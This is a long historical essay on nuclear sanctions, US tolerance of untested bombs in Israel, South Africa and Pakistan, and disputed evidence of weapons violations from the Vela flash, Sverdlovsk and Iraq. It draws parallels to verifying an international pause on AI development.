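Pakistan was much more vulnerable. It was counting on $1.2 billion that the IMF had agreed to lend but had not yet paid, and the United States and its partners blocked the money. Pakistan's foreign currency reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November, and its government cut its growth forecast from 6% to 3.1%. Pakistan caused some of this itself when it froze all foreign currency accounts on the day of its first tests to prevent a run on the banks, and Pakistanis abroad stopped sending money home.

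The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) estimated much smaller costs, with losses as low as $320 million for India and $57 million for Pakistan, and $161 million for the United States, according to Rediff's *Sanctions Have Little Impact On India, Pak*. Japanese, European and other Asian companies had replaced American suppliers. The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because the commission estimated the effect of American sanctions, while Pakistan's worst trouble came from IMF money that a whole coalition had withheld. American sanctions alone probably did little harm to either country.

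How much each country suffered from sanctions also had little to do with what it had done. India had tested first and without warning, but Pakistan suffered more because its economy was weaker.

### How the sanctions came off

The day after India's first tests, Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa borrowed Franklin Roosevelt's words about Pearl Harbor to condemn them, as the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* recalls. Less than two months later the Senate voted 98–0 to relax the sanctions. Grimmett and the Congressional Research Service give the main steps:

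| Date | Change in US sanctions |
|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | A new law exempts credit for food exports |
| 21 July 1998 | Washington says it will not obstruct IMF talks with Pakistan |
| 7 November 1998 | Clinton announces one-year waivers for trade finance, investment guarantees and bank lending |
| 27 October 1999 | Clinton uses a new, open-ended power to waive many sanctions on India and fewer on Pakistan |
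| 22 September 2001 | President George W. Bush waives the remaining nuclear sanctions on both |

American farmers were the first to win relief from the sanctions. Pakistan had bought 81 million bushels of American wheat in 1997, nearly all of it on credit guaranteed by the US government. Clinton signed the exemption the day before Pakistan closed bids for another large order. Officials made the concession on IMF talks a week later, when they feared that Pakistan would default on $32 billion of foreign debt. By August 2001 the Bush administration wanted to ease the sanctions on India to improve relations. After the attacks of 11 September it also needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and it waived the remaining sanctions within two weeks.

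Governments made these decisions because punishing India and Pakistan had become expensive and other interests came first. They had no doubt about the tests, and that certainty had helped to start the sanctions, but it did not help to sustain them.

In September 1998 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan told the United Nations that they were prepared to join the test ban treaty within a year, and Clinton cited "positive steps" when he eased the sanctions, but neither country signed the treaty. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, spent much of the next two years negotiating with India. Privately he thought that India and Pakistan should stay in "a purgatory" until they renounced nuclear weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024). But by the summer of 1998 he had dropped the demand that India join the NPT soon, and asked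 instead for an end to tests and to the production of fissile material, limits on missiles and aircraft, and tighter export controls. India yielded little, but Clinton still visited in March 2000, and India's parliament gave him a standing ovation.

In July 2005 Bush went further and offered India civilian nuclear cooperation. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept its weapons. Congress changed the law in 2006 to allow this. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had formed in response to India's first test, exempted India from its rule against supplying countries without full safeguards. Pakistan did not get a similar deal.

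A new test would still carry a penalty. The waivers that Congress authorised in 1999 lapse if either country explodes another device, and the 2006 law allows Washington to end its nuclear cooperation with India if India does. This may partly explain why neither country has tested since 1998, though both had other reasons to stop.

Morrow and Carriere think Washington lifted the sanctions too soon for anyone to judge whether they could have changed policy. They also suggest that the threat of sanctions may have delayed the tests by many years. An episode in late 1995 offers some support for this. The United States detected preparations for a test in India and protested strongly, and the government of P. V. Narasimha Rao reportedly backed away. Washington had evidence in time to act on it, which it did not have in May 1998. But nobody can tell how much the threat of sanctions contributed to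 Rao's decision.

### Seventeen days in May

After India tested, Clinton's most urgent aim was to stop Pakistan from testing too. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, told him by telephone that he could give no assurance. Clinton then sent Talbott to Islamabad with General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region and had friends in the Pakistani army. Zinni later said, in Dawn's *Sharif govt refused to receive US N-delegation*, that Sharif's government at first refused to receive them and the army chief had to intervene.

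An American official said the envoys were "not going empty-handed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan Gets Full-Court Press From U.S. on Tests*. There was talk of compensation for F-16 fighters that Pakistan had bought but Washington had refused to deliver since 1990. According to The Diplomat, Talbott promised large amounts of financial and military aid and an invitation for Sharif to visit Washington. He also argued that Pakistan would lose more than India if it tested. Sharif said he had not decided, but that pressure at home was "mounting by the hour".

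Talbott flew from Islamabad to the G-8 summit in Birmingham, where he spoke to reporters on 17 May. The White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1998) records his impression that the Pakistanis faced a hard choice and had not yet made it. They had not given him a list of what would persuade them not to test, and they did not think outsiders could remove the problem posed by India's tests. A reporter told him that Pakistan's foreign minister had just said the cabinet had decided to test.

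The G-8 leaders warned that they would treat a Pakistani test as they had treated India's. This was a weak threat, because they had condemned India without agreeing on joint sanctions. The G-8 did not agree to oppose loans until June, after Pakistan had tested. If the leaders had punished India harder in the first week, Pakistan might have had more to fear from testing and more reason to think that restraint would benefit it. But domestic pressure might still have led it to test.

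On 21 May Clinton telephoned Russian president Boris Yeltsin. Clinton said his efforts to hold Pakistan back had worked so far, but that India had stepped up its warlike talk about Kashmir, which both countries claim, and might push Pakistan too far. The White House's *Telephone Conversation with Russian President Boris Yeltsin* (1998) shows that Clinton asked Yeltsin to call India's prime minister, and that Yeltsin promised to do so at once.

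Pakistan tested a week later. Sharif called the decision "inevitable" and told the nation, "We have settled the account of the nuclear blasts by India." He seems to have lost less of the American offer than Talbott's warning implied. By December he was in Washington discussing a settlement of the F-16 money with Clinton (Clinton Library, 1998).

### Matching in secret and matching in public

Pakistan started trying to match India long before 1998, without waiting for proof that India had a bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said in 1965 that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb. In January 1972, by then the country's leader, he gathered its scientists in Multan and told them he wanted a bomb. India already had a reactor and a plant for separating plutonium, but its first test was more than two years away.

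Fear of an Indian bomb was only part of Bhutto's motive. Pakistan had just lost a war with India, and in that war it lost its eastern half, which became Bangladesh. Miller and Scheinman say that Pakistan wanted nuclear weapons partly to make up for its weaker conventional forces, a reason that would have existed even without an Indian nuclear programme. India's 1974 test then spurred the project on. Later that year Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, offered Bhutto his knowledge of uranium enrichment, which became Pakistan's main route to the bomb.

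Pakistan waited much longer to match India in public. It could not answer the 1974 test with one of its own because it had no device. The Congressional Research Service thinks Pakistan probably gained the ability to make one in the 1980s, and Sharif said it could have tested years before it did. It held back even though it had known since at least late 1995 that Indian scientists could test soon after getting permission. The research service thinks scientists in both countries were ready, and the politicians on each side were waiting for the other to go first. Pakistan had the stronger reason to wait because it had more to lose from foreign anger.

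India's tests changed that calculation. Sharif now faced enormous pressure at home to test, and he could hope that other countries would be more forgiving of the second state to do so. Pakistan needed only 17 days to arrange its explosions because it had done most of the work in secret. Its suspicions about India had been reason enough to build the bomb, but it exploded one only because India had tested publicly.

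Under an AI pause, secret matching would probably be a greater danger than open matching. A government has some reason to reveal a bomb, because that helps deter attack, but it could use a powerful AI model for research, espionage or weapons design without revealing it.

Two rival neighbours provide little evidence for a general rule. India and Pakistan had already fought three wars by 1998, and India's government changed in the same year that their nuclear capabilities became public. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had long wanted to test, took power in March at the head of a fragile coalition, and many analysts think it tested partly to strengthen its position at home. The two rounds of sanctions are not independent cases either, because Pakistan tested in response to India and the same governments punished both within weeks. These cases show that a state can start to match a rival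 without public proof, and that sanctions can collapse even when nobody disputes the facts, but they don't show how often either would happen elsewhere.

A rival's public nuclear test doesn't always bring a quick public response, even from a country that feels threatened by it. China first tested in 1964, two years after beating India in a border war, and the Congressional Research Service sees the rivalry with China as the original reason for India's nuclear programme. Yet India took ten years to respond with a single explosion, which it called peaceful, and 34 years to declare itself a nuclear power.

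According to *Testing in the 21st Century*, a study by India's Takshashila Institution of what would happen if countries resumed nuclear testing, a Chinese test would probably lead India to test more advanced weapons, and Pakistan would then do the same.

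## How governments treated states suspected of having an untested bomb

Pakistan had the means to build a bomb for about a decade before it tested one. South Africa built six and dismantled them without a confirmed test, and Israel has never admitted to having any. American officials knew a good deal about all three programmes, while the rest of the world had mostly reports and rumours. These cases are the closest nuclear parallels to a secret AI training run that one government has detected but cannot prove in public.

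Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, used declassified documents and interviews to test many writers' conclusion that Washington simply made exceptions for its friends. They found that in each case the United States first tried to stop the country from getting a bomb, even when this strained a useful relationship. When officials realised they had failed, they sought more limited deals under which the country would not test or announce its weapons, and sometimes would not assemble them or pass nuclear material to others. Rabinowitz (2014), in *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, had already described the understanding with Israel as the first of three such deals.

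Rabinowitz and Miller see these bargains as a continuation of American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. In Good Authority's *Why the Iran deal is a logical extension of U.S. nonproliferation policy*, they explain that some American officials thought a hidden bomb would put less pressure on other countries to build their own. If that is right, Washington got something useful in return for tolerating the weapons, though Rabinowitz and Miller's critics suspect it would have tolerated them anyway.

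### Israel and the meaning of "introduce"

Israel secretly began building a nuclear site near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958, and the United States worked out its purpose in December 1960. Under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, American scientists visited about once a year. *Plutonium in the Textile Plant* (Larkin, 2018) reports that the Israelis hid the underground floors from the 1962 visitors by putting up temporary brick walls in front of the lifts, and dates Israel's first two crude bombs to 1967. Yet *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) recounts that in January 1968 the State Department's official view was still that Israel had not started making any. The doubt was real at this stage, and because of it Washington missed the years when pressure was most likely to work.

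Israel had promised not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. While negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets in November 1968, Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, and Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, discussed what the promise meant. Warnke thought that having nuclear weapons counted as introducing them, while Rabin thought a country also had to test and declare them. Warnke later said that Rabin's answer made him realise Israel already had the bomb.

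Richard Nixon became president two months later, and his officials spent the spring and summer of 1969 arguing about what to do. Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969...*, show that the Pentagon's leaders wanted to use the jets, which Israel had bought but not yet received, as leverage. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it. The State Department wanted to try persuasion first. Joseph Sisco, its senior official for the region, doubted that anything short of an open confrontation would work, and he expected one to cause a political uproar at home.

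In July, Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, set out the case for silence in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (Kissinger, 1969). He wrote that the United States would like to prevent Israel from having nuclear weapons but could not control its programme, and might not want to try. It might, however, persuade Israel to keep them secret, which he thought would be enough because the international implications were "not triggered until it becomes public knowledge". He also gave the arguments against this. The United States would become complicit and would have trouble defending its record if the story came out, and Israel could reveal its weapons indirectly but unmistakably without breaking any promise.

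Kissinger told Nixon that Israel was "more likely than almost any other country" to use its nuclear weapons, according to Ynetnews' *Kissinger in 1969*. But punishing Israel would have created the publicity he hoped to avoid. According to the Nixon Foundation's summary of his reasoning, if Washington withheld the jets and Israel complained in public, Washington would have to either explain itself by revealing the bomb or deliver the jets after all. Kissinger and Nixon feared that revealing the bomb would lead the Soviet Union to offer nuclear backing to the Arab states.

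Nixon decided against using the jet sale as leverage, and cancelling it would have been politically disastrous at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*. Packard and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, therefore had no threat to make when they met Rabin on 29 July. They asked whether Israel would sign the NPT, hold off deploying its Jericho missile and promise not to possess nuclear weapons. Rabin put off answering for more than two months.

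On 26 September Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone in the Oval Office. No record of the conversation has surfaced, and even Kissinger seems to have known only part of it. He later noted that Nixon had told Meir his main concern was that Israel make no "visible introduction" of nuclear weapons and hold no tests. In October Rabin finally gave his answers, including an assurance that Israel would "not become a nuclear power". Kissinger asked how that differed from a promise not to possess the weapons. Rabin replied only that his government preferred its own wording. Kissinger advised Nixon to accept the wording because it would give the administration a written reason to stop pressing. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the NPT.

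Israel kept its weapons and received its jets, and American diplomats gave it some protection at meetings of the NPT's members. Nixon could keep supporting the treaty in public without having to punish a friend or explain why he had not. The bargain was also easy to monitor. American inspectors could not prove that Israel had no bomb, but an announcement would have been public, and instruments would probably have detected a test of any size.

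The White House also ended the visits to Dimona, giving up a source of information, though a poor one. It didn't tell lower-level officials, some of whom were still trying to arrange another visit in mid-1970. By 1975 the CIA was convinced that Israel had the bomb, but the State Department refused to say so to Congress. One reason, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), was that a leaked statement "would have the effect of fact" and cause trouble in the Middle East and among America's allies.

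### The test site in the Kalahari

South Africa's programme came to light while the government was still preparing a test. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had seen what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and American satellites soon photographed it too. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany pressed South Africa to stop. France had particular influence because its companies were building the country's first nuclear power station. On 23 August President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test. Two months later its prime minister, John Vorster, said he was not aware of making any such promise, but South Africa abandoned the site.

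The governments involved did not have to agree on whether South Africa had a bomb. It had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium for one, and its scientists later said that the first explosion at the site would have been a trial without a uranium core. The governments also did not have to rely much on one another's word. The Soviet Union first gave its warning privately and had good reason to embarrass the West, but Washington could check the warning with its own photographs of the desert. Photographs might also help to check a report of a new data centre, but they would not reveal a training run inside an existing one, which would involve no new construction.

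South Africa went on to build its weapons. Ronald Reagan cared more about resisting the Soviet Union than about the NPT, and his administration stopped confronting South Africa over the programme and settled for an understanding about tests. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), which assesses the work of Rabinowitz and Miller, the historian Hal Brands credits American pressure with helping to keep South Africa's weapons hidden until the country gave them up. An American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans in September 1979, and it is still disputed whether South Africa or Israel had tested in secret.

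The pressure probably explains only part of South Africa's silence. Its leaders planned to keep the weapons secret unless the country was in serious danger, and then to reveal them, or even test one, so that Western governments would come to its aid. In the late 1980s, during the war in Angola, engineers went back to the Kalahari and put a shed over one of the shafts. South Africa might have abandoned its restraint if it had suffered a military disaster. But the war ended, the government dismantled the bombs, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed their existence only in 1993.

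### Pakistan's yearly certificate

The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment plant. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said Washington still objected to the nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Miller and Scheinman note that the United States suspended the sanctions in 1981 in return for Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

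In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about its secret efforts to obtain bomb parts. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, one worry was that publicity could endanger American aid. Zia denied everything, and Walters reported that Zia either did not know or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met", according to Dawn.

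*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes a debate inside the Reagan administration over whether to enforce the "red lines" it had drawn for Pakistan. An official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suggested that the State Department might have influenced the trial of a Pakistani smuggler because it feared upsetting relations with Pakistan. If so, the government was helping to keep evidence out of public view.

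Congress wanted a firmer rule. Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn proposed to stop aid unless the president could certify that Pakistan neither had a nuclear explosive device nor was developing one. No honest president could have signed that. The version that Reagan signed into law on 8 August 1985 was easier to satisfy. It became known as the Pressler Amendment after one of its sponsors, Senator Larry Pressler, although he writes in an extract published by Penguin India that he never called it that. Pakistan could receive American aid or military equipment in a given year only if the president certified in writing that:

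- Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device
- the aid would "reduce significantly the risk" that it would come to possess one

Under the Glenn Amendment, a country kept its aid until the president found that it had exploded a device. The Pressler Amendment reversed this burden of proof for Pakistan, stopping its aid unless the president certified every year that it did not have a nuclear device. In principle, any serious doubt should have counted against Pakistan.

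In practice, the effect of the Pressler Amendment depended on the word "possess". A president could believe that Pakistan had enriched enough uranium for a bomb and made most of the other parts, and still say that it did not possess a device if nobody had put the parts together. Rabin had used "introduce" in much the same way, and both disputed words set the limit at a step that outsiders were unlikely to see.

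Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* points out that the other condition was a matter of judgement, and argues that on balance the amendment favoured continued aid. The administration could argue that aid gave it influence over Pakistan and that ending the aid would remove Pakistan's main reason for restraint. That argument sounded more urgent as Pakistan came closer to a bomb.

The law had its hardest test in 1987. In July American customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Canadian businessman born in Pakistan, for trying to buy a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges. Another law, the Solarz Amendment, required the United States to cut off aid to countries that smuggled American goods for a bomb. Kenneth Adelman, the director of ACDA, wanted to enforce it. Pakistan was already enriching uranium beyond the American red line, and Adelman thought the president would lose more credibility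 if he didn't show resolve, according to summaries of his memos published by the Wilson Center. In November George Shultz, the secretary of state, recommended that Washington "now certify" that Pakistan had no device, as Adelman (1987) recorded in *Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Memorandum from Kenneth Adelman for the President*. Reagan did so in December, and in January 1988 he waived the Solarz penalty. The National Security Archive says his White House used loopholes to avoid enforcing the sanctions.

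Reagan signed the certification again in 1988, and George H. W. Bush signed it in October 1989. When Bush refused a year later, the aid stopped and Pakistan could not collect 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered, as Pressler later reminded the Senate (Congressional Record, 1995).

The end of the war in Afghanistan only partly explains why Bush did not certify in 1990 that Pakistan had no nuclear device. The last Soviet troops had left in February 1989, eight months before he signed his only certificate. American officials also reportedly learned in 1990 that Pakistan had shaped highly enriched uranium into bomb cores, which made it much harder to say that it had no device. But Adelman had thought the evidence strong enough to stop the aid in 1987, and Bush probably could have signed again in 1990 if he had needed Pakistan as much as Reagan had.

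### How silence helped, and what it cost

These governments were fairly sure of the facts by the time they chose tolerance. Nixon believed that Israel had the bomb, and Reagan's officials knew roughly how far Pakistan had got. They could hold back because there was no public proof. Even a well-informed president, if he can say that the facts are unclear, can postpone a penalty that the law would otherwise require or decline to ask a question whose answer would oblige him to act.

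The lack of public proof could also help a suspect's rivals. Arab leaders did not have to explain to their people why they had no answer to an Israeli test, because Israel never held one. Miller and Scheinman report the argument that an open declaration would have given Israel's neighbours more reason to seek the bomb. This argument has some merit, but Iraq and Libya sought one anyway. India moved towards usable weapons in the late 1980s as Pakistan's programme advanced, but it did not test again until 1998, and Pakistan did not test at all before then. Silence seems to have delayed open matching more than it prevented secret matching. It did not remove the danger of an attack either, since Burr finds that American officials worried in 1984 and 1985 about an Indian strike on Pakistan's nuclear sites.

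Miller and Rabinowitz point out that no wave of proliferation followed the deals with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. This is weak evidence that the deals worked, because few countries have ever built nuclear weapons and no wave followed the public tests of 1998 either.

Opacity also has drawbacks. Miller and Scheinman summarise a critique by McGeorge Bundy, William Crowe and Sidney Drell, who argued that governments can hardly negotiate limits on a weapons programme that does not officially exist. Israel also cannot explain when it would use its weapons, so it cannot easily reassure a neighbour that has no plans to attack it. Within Israel, official secrecy prevents public debate about who controls the weapons and how safe they are. Cohen and Burr add that the arrangement exposes the United States to complaints of a double standard whenever it tells another country to obey the NPT.

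The certificates also support Hymans's complaint that, without a test, guesswork and political pressure decide a country's nuclear status. From 1985 to 1989 American presidents had a motive to underestimate Pakistan's progress, while in the 1990s American officials appear to have overestimated North Korea's. The uncertainty can also benefit the suspected state. According to Miller and Scheinman, ambiguity helped Israel get advanced conventional weapons from American presidents who feared that Israel might otherwise rely on nuclear ones.

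Defenders of ambiguity reply that it makes weapons easier to give up. South Africa dismantled its nuclear arsenal before admitting it had one, and no country has given up an arsenal that it built and declared. South Africa is only one case, and its rulers were about to lose power, but a government finds it easier to reverse a policy it never announced.

A similar bargain over AI would probably be less useful. An untested bomb is hard to rely on, especially if its design is new, so a country that agrees not to test gives up some assurance that its bomb works. Other governments could ask an AI holdout not to release or advertise its model, and could see whether it complied. But the holdout's own scientists and spies could keep using and perhaps improving the model without outsiders knowing.

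### Would friends have been tolerated anyway?

Israel, South Africa and Pakistan were all useful to the United States, so it is hard to tell whether Washington tolerated their weapons because they were hidden or because the countries were friends. Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum edited by Maddux and Macdonald, argues that friendship mattered more. He finds Rabinowitz's book more convincing than her article with Miller because it covers the bargaining and the differences between presidents more fully. He writes that the Cold War "clearly trumped" the effort to stop nuclear weapons when the two conflicted. Julia Macdonald similarly suspects that Washington would have gone further in the Phantom jet sale, perhaps by tying it to the NPT, if Israel had mattered less to the United States.

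Washington had the means to pressure Israel. Larkin recalls that after Israel invaded Egypt in 1956, President Eisenhower threatened to withdraw aid and support UN sanctions, and Israel agreed to pull back. Nixon had comparable leverage through the sale of Phantom jets but chose not to use it.

Soviet policy towards India also supports Nuti, who draws on research by the historian Balazs Szalontai. Moscow objected in the late 1960s when India criticised the NPT, because it feared that West Germany would follow India's example. But it did not criticise India's test in 1974, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. The Soviet Union thus tolerated a friendly state's bomb even after a public explosion, when it could no longer use doubt as an excuse.

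Friendship does not explain everything. If Nixon had cared only about keeping Israel as an ally, he would have had little reason to ask Meir not to test, and Kissinger would not have written pages about the effects of publicity. Larkin describes an argument by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson that fits this part of the record better. They think Washington kept quiet because it did not expect to reverse the programme, and exposing a violation it could not stop would have weakened the norm against nuclear weapons. Miller and Rabinowitz also point to North Korea, which was not an American ally. In 1994, when North Korea probably had enough plutonium for a bomb, Washington accepted a freeze and a promise to dismantle the plants later, without demanding the plutonium at once.

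The most likely explanation is that American presidents had their own reasons to tolerate these programmes, and that secrecy made it politically easier for them to do so. The cases of Israel and South Africa make it difficult to judge how much secrecy helped because, unlike Pakistan, neither country ever conducted an undisputed nuclear test.

### Pakistan with and without a test

Pakistan is the closest case to a controlled comparison because the United States responded to the same country, with the same rival and much the same programme, before and after there was public proof that it had a bomb.

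| Year | Public proof? | Washington's need for Pakistan | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, before the Soviet invasion | No | Low | Cut off aid |
| 1981–88 | No | High | Restored aid and, from 1985, certified that Pakistan had no device |
| 1990 | No | Low | Cut off aid |
| 1998 | Yes | Low | Imposed sanctions within two days |
| 2001 | Yes | High | Waived the remaining nuclear sanctions |

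The United States punished Pakistan when it did not need Pakistan's help and relented when it did, whether or not there was public proof of a bomb. It acted on intelligence alone in 1979 and 1990, but waived sanctions in 2001 even though Pakistan had openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The 1989 decision fits less well, because Bush certified Pakistan after the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. These decisions all concern one country, and each affected the next. For example, the United States had less aid left to cut in 1998 because it had already cut so much in 1990.

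The test changed how a president could avoid the penalty. Reagan only had to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. After May 1998 nobody could have certified that, so Clinton had to wait for Congress to change the law. Congress soon did, so the test made the penalty only somewhat harder to avoid.

A larger change was that more governments joined in. Bush could enforce the Pressler Amendment without persuading other governments that the intelligence was right, because the aid and the F-16s were America's to withhold. After the public tests of 1998, the G-8 and other donors also withheld money.

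## Cases in which the evidence of a violation was itself disputed

By the time American presidents chose to tolerate the Israeli and Pakistani nuclear programmes, they had few doubts about what those countries were doing. In other cases, governments have had to respond to evidence that experts disputed. A flash over the southern ocean in 1979, an anthrax outbreak in a Soviet city the same year and a tiny tremor in western China in 2020 led to accusations, denials and talks. Disputed evidence led to war in Iraq, where the suspected weapons turned out not to exist.

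### The double flash of 1979

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces two flashes of light. The first lasts about a thousandth of a second and ends when the fireball's shock wave heats the surrounding air until it turns opaque and hides the core. As the shock wave cools, the core shines through again in a second, much longer flash. The United States put light sensors on its Vela satellites to look for this pattern.

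Early on 22 September 1979, two sensors on the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before, all from known nuclear explosions. In October, a CIA-sponsored panel of scientists judged the signals "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere" (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*).

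The White House convened its own panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel concentrated on a mismatch between the two sensors' readings of the second flash's brightness, which *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) examines in detail. The readings should have matched for a distant fireball, but could have differed for something small and close to the satellite. In mid-1980 the panel concluded that the signal was more likely sunlight reflected from debris thrown off when a small meteoroid hit the satellite. American aircraft had also searched the air for radioactive debris and found none.

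Other government experts disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory studied underwater sound recordings and thought they pointed to an explosion near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. Burr and Cohen report that a senior intelligence official called the White House study a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations".

Later research makes a nuclear test seem the likelier explanation, but nobody has proved that there was one or shown who was responsible. Solar panels covered most of the satellite, so Wright thinks a collision would have sent much of the debris away from the sensors' field of view. He attributes the anomaly to the satellite's age, because its readings also looked abnormal in tests after the event. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) also cites the underwater recordings and traces of iodine-131, a short-lived product of nuclear fission,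 in Australian sheep. Most suspicion falls on Israel, perhaps with South African help, since South Africa apparently did not yet have enough enriched uranium for a bomb of its own.

A finding against Israel would have been awkward for President Carter. The Glenn Amendment could have required him to cut off aid to Israel, and he had brokered its peace treaty with Egypt only six months before the flash. An atmospheric test would also have violated the 1963 treaty banning such tests, which Israel and South Africa had both joined. Carter was asking the Senate to approve a new arms treaty with the Soviet Union at the time, and the treaty's critics doubted that the United States could detect violations. In February 1980 he wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test, but his government never said so publicly.

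The doubts of Ruina's panel suited the White House, which did not want to resolve them. But none of this shows that the panel slanted its work, because the anomaly was real.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975 that bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

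Rumours of the outbreak reached the West through Soviet émigrés. In March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference in Geneva, the United States said publicly that the outbreak might have come from a germ weapons plant. It suspected Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. The Soviet government replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. This was plausible, because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and people can catch it from meat. Autopsies and a map of the victims' movements could have settled the matter, but the Soviet authorities controlled both. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on the case, thought for years that the Soviet account might be true.

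The United States never took a formal complaint about Sverdlovsk to the Security Council. Ronald Reagan's administration listed it among Soviet treaty violations but imposed no specific penalty for it. In 1981 the administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying a poison called "yellow rain" for use in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that samples of yellow rain were mostly bee droppings. The weakness of that accusation probably made it easier to dismiss the sound one about Sverdlovsk.

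The best evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that worked on germ weapons, including antibiotic-resistant plague. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. The Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat soon after signing the treaty, and the wider programme had employed tens of thousands of people.

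Britain and the United States now had a much stronger case than in 1980, but they pressed it mostly in private because they wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the arms talks with him to succeed. British and American experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991, and their hosts denied everything.

In May 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk when it happened. Scientists could then check the admission. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the authorities, and the samples showed that victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson took a team to the city and reported in 1994 that, on a single day, most victims had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long downwind of Compound 19. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line.

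The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the closest historical parallel to a secret AI training programme, because it needed no explosion and used ordinary-looking buildings. Daley, drawing on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, notes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the programme violated, still has no standing system of inspection, and Daley blames this partly on disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. The programme had tens of thousands of workers but stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years, and outsiders learned of it through an accident and a defection.

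### Iraq and the missing weapons

Iraq had cheated before. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret nuclear programme that earlier safeguards inspections had missed. In 1995, after years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. UN inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so by 2002 other governments had little recent information.

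American officials spoke as though they had plenty of evidence against Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In October an official intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's own analysts disputed the nuclear claim. Energy Department experts thought the suspicious aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for rockets, not for enriching uranium.

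The Security Council voted unanimously in November to give Iraq a last chance to disarm as required, and inspectors returned. Iraq now had to prove that it had no weapons. It had secretly destroyed many in 1991 without keeping full records, so it could not account for everything it had made. American officials treated the gaps as evidence of hidden stocks.

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, showed the UN Security Council satellite photographs, played intercepted conversations and summarised what informants had said. He was trying to turn private signals into a public one. Other governments could study the photographs but not question the informants. The claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up.

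The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months and found no stockpiles. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed months more. The United States and Britain failed to win the Council's approval for war and invaded on 20 March.

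An American-led team then searched the country for more than a year. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the war began. Saddam Hussein had let some doubt remain, partly to deter Iran. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

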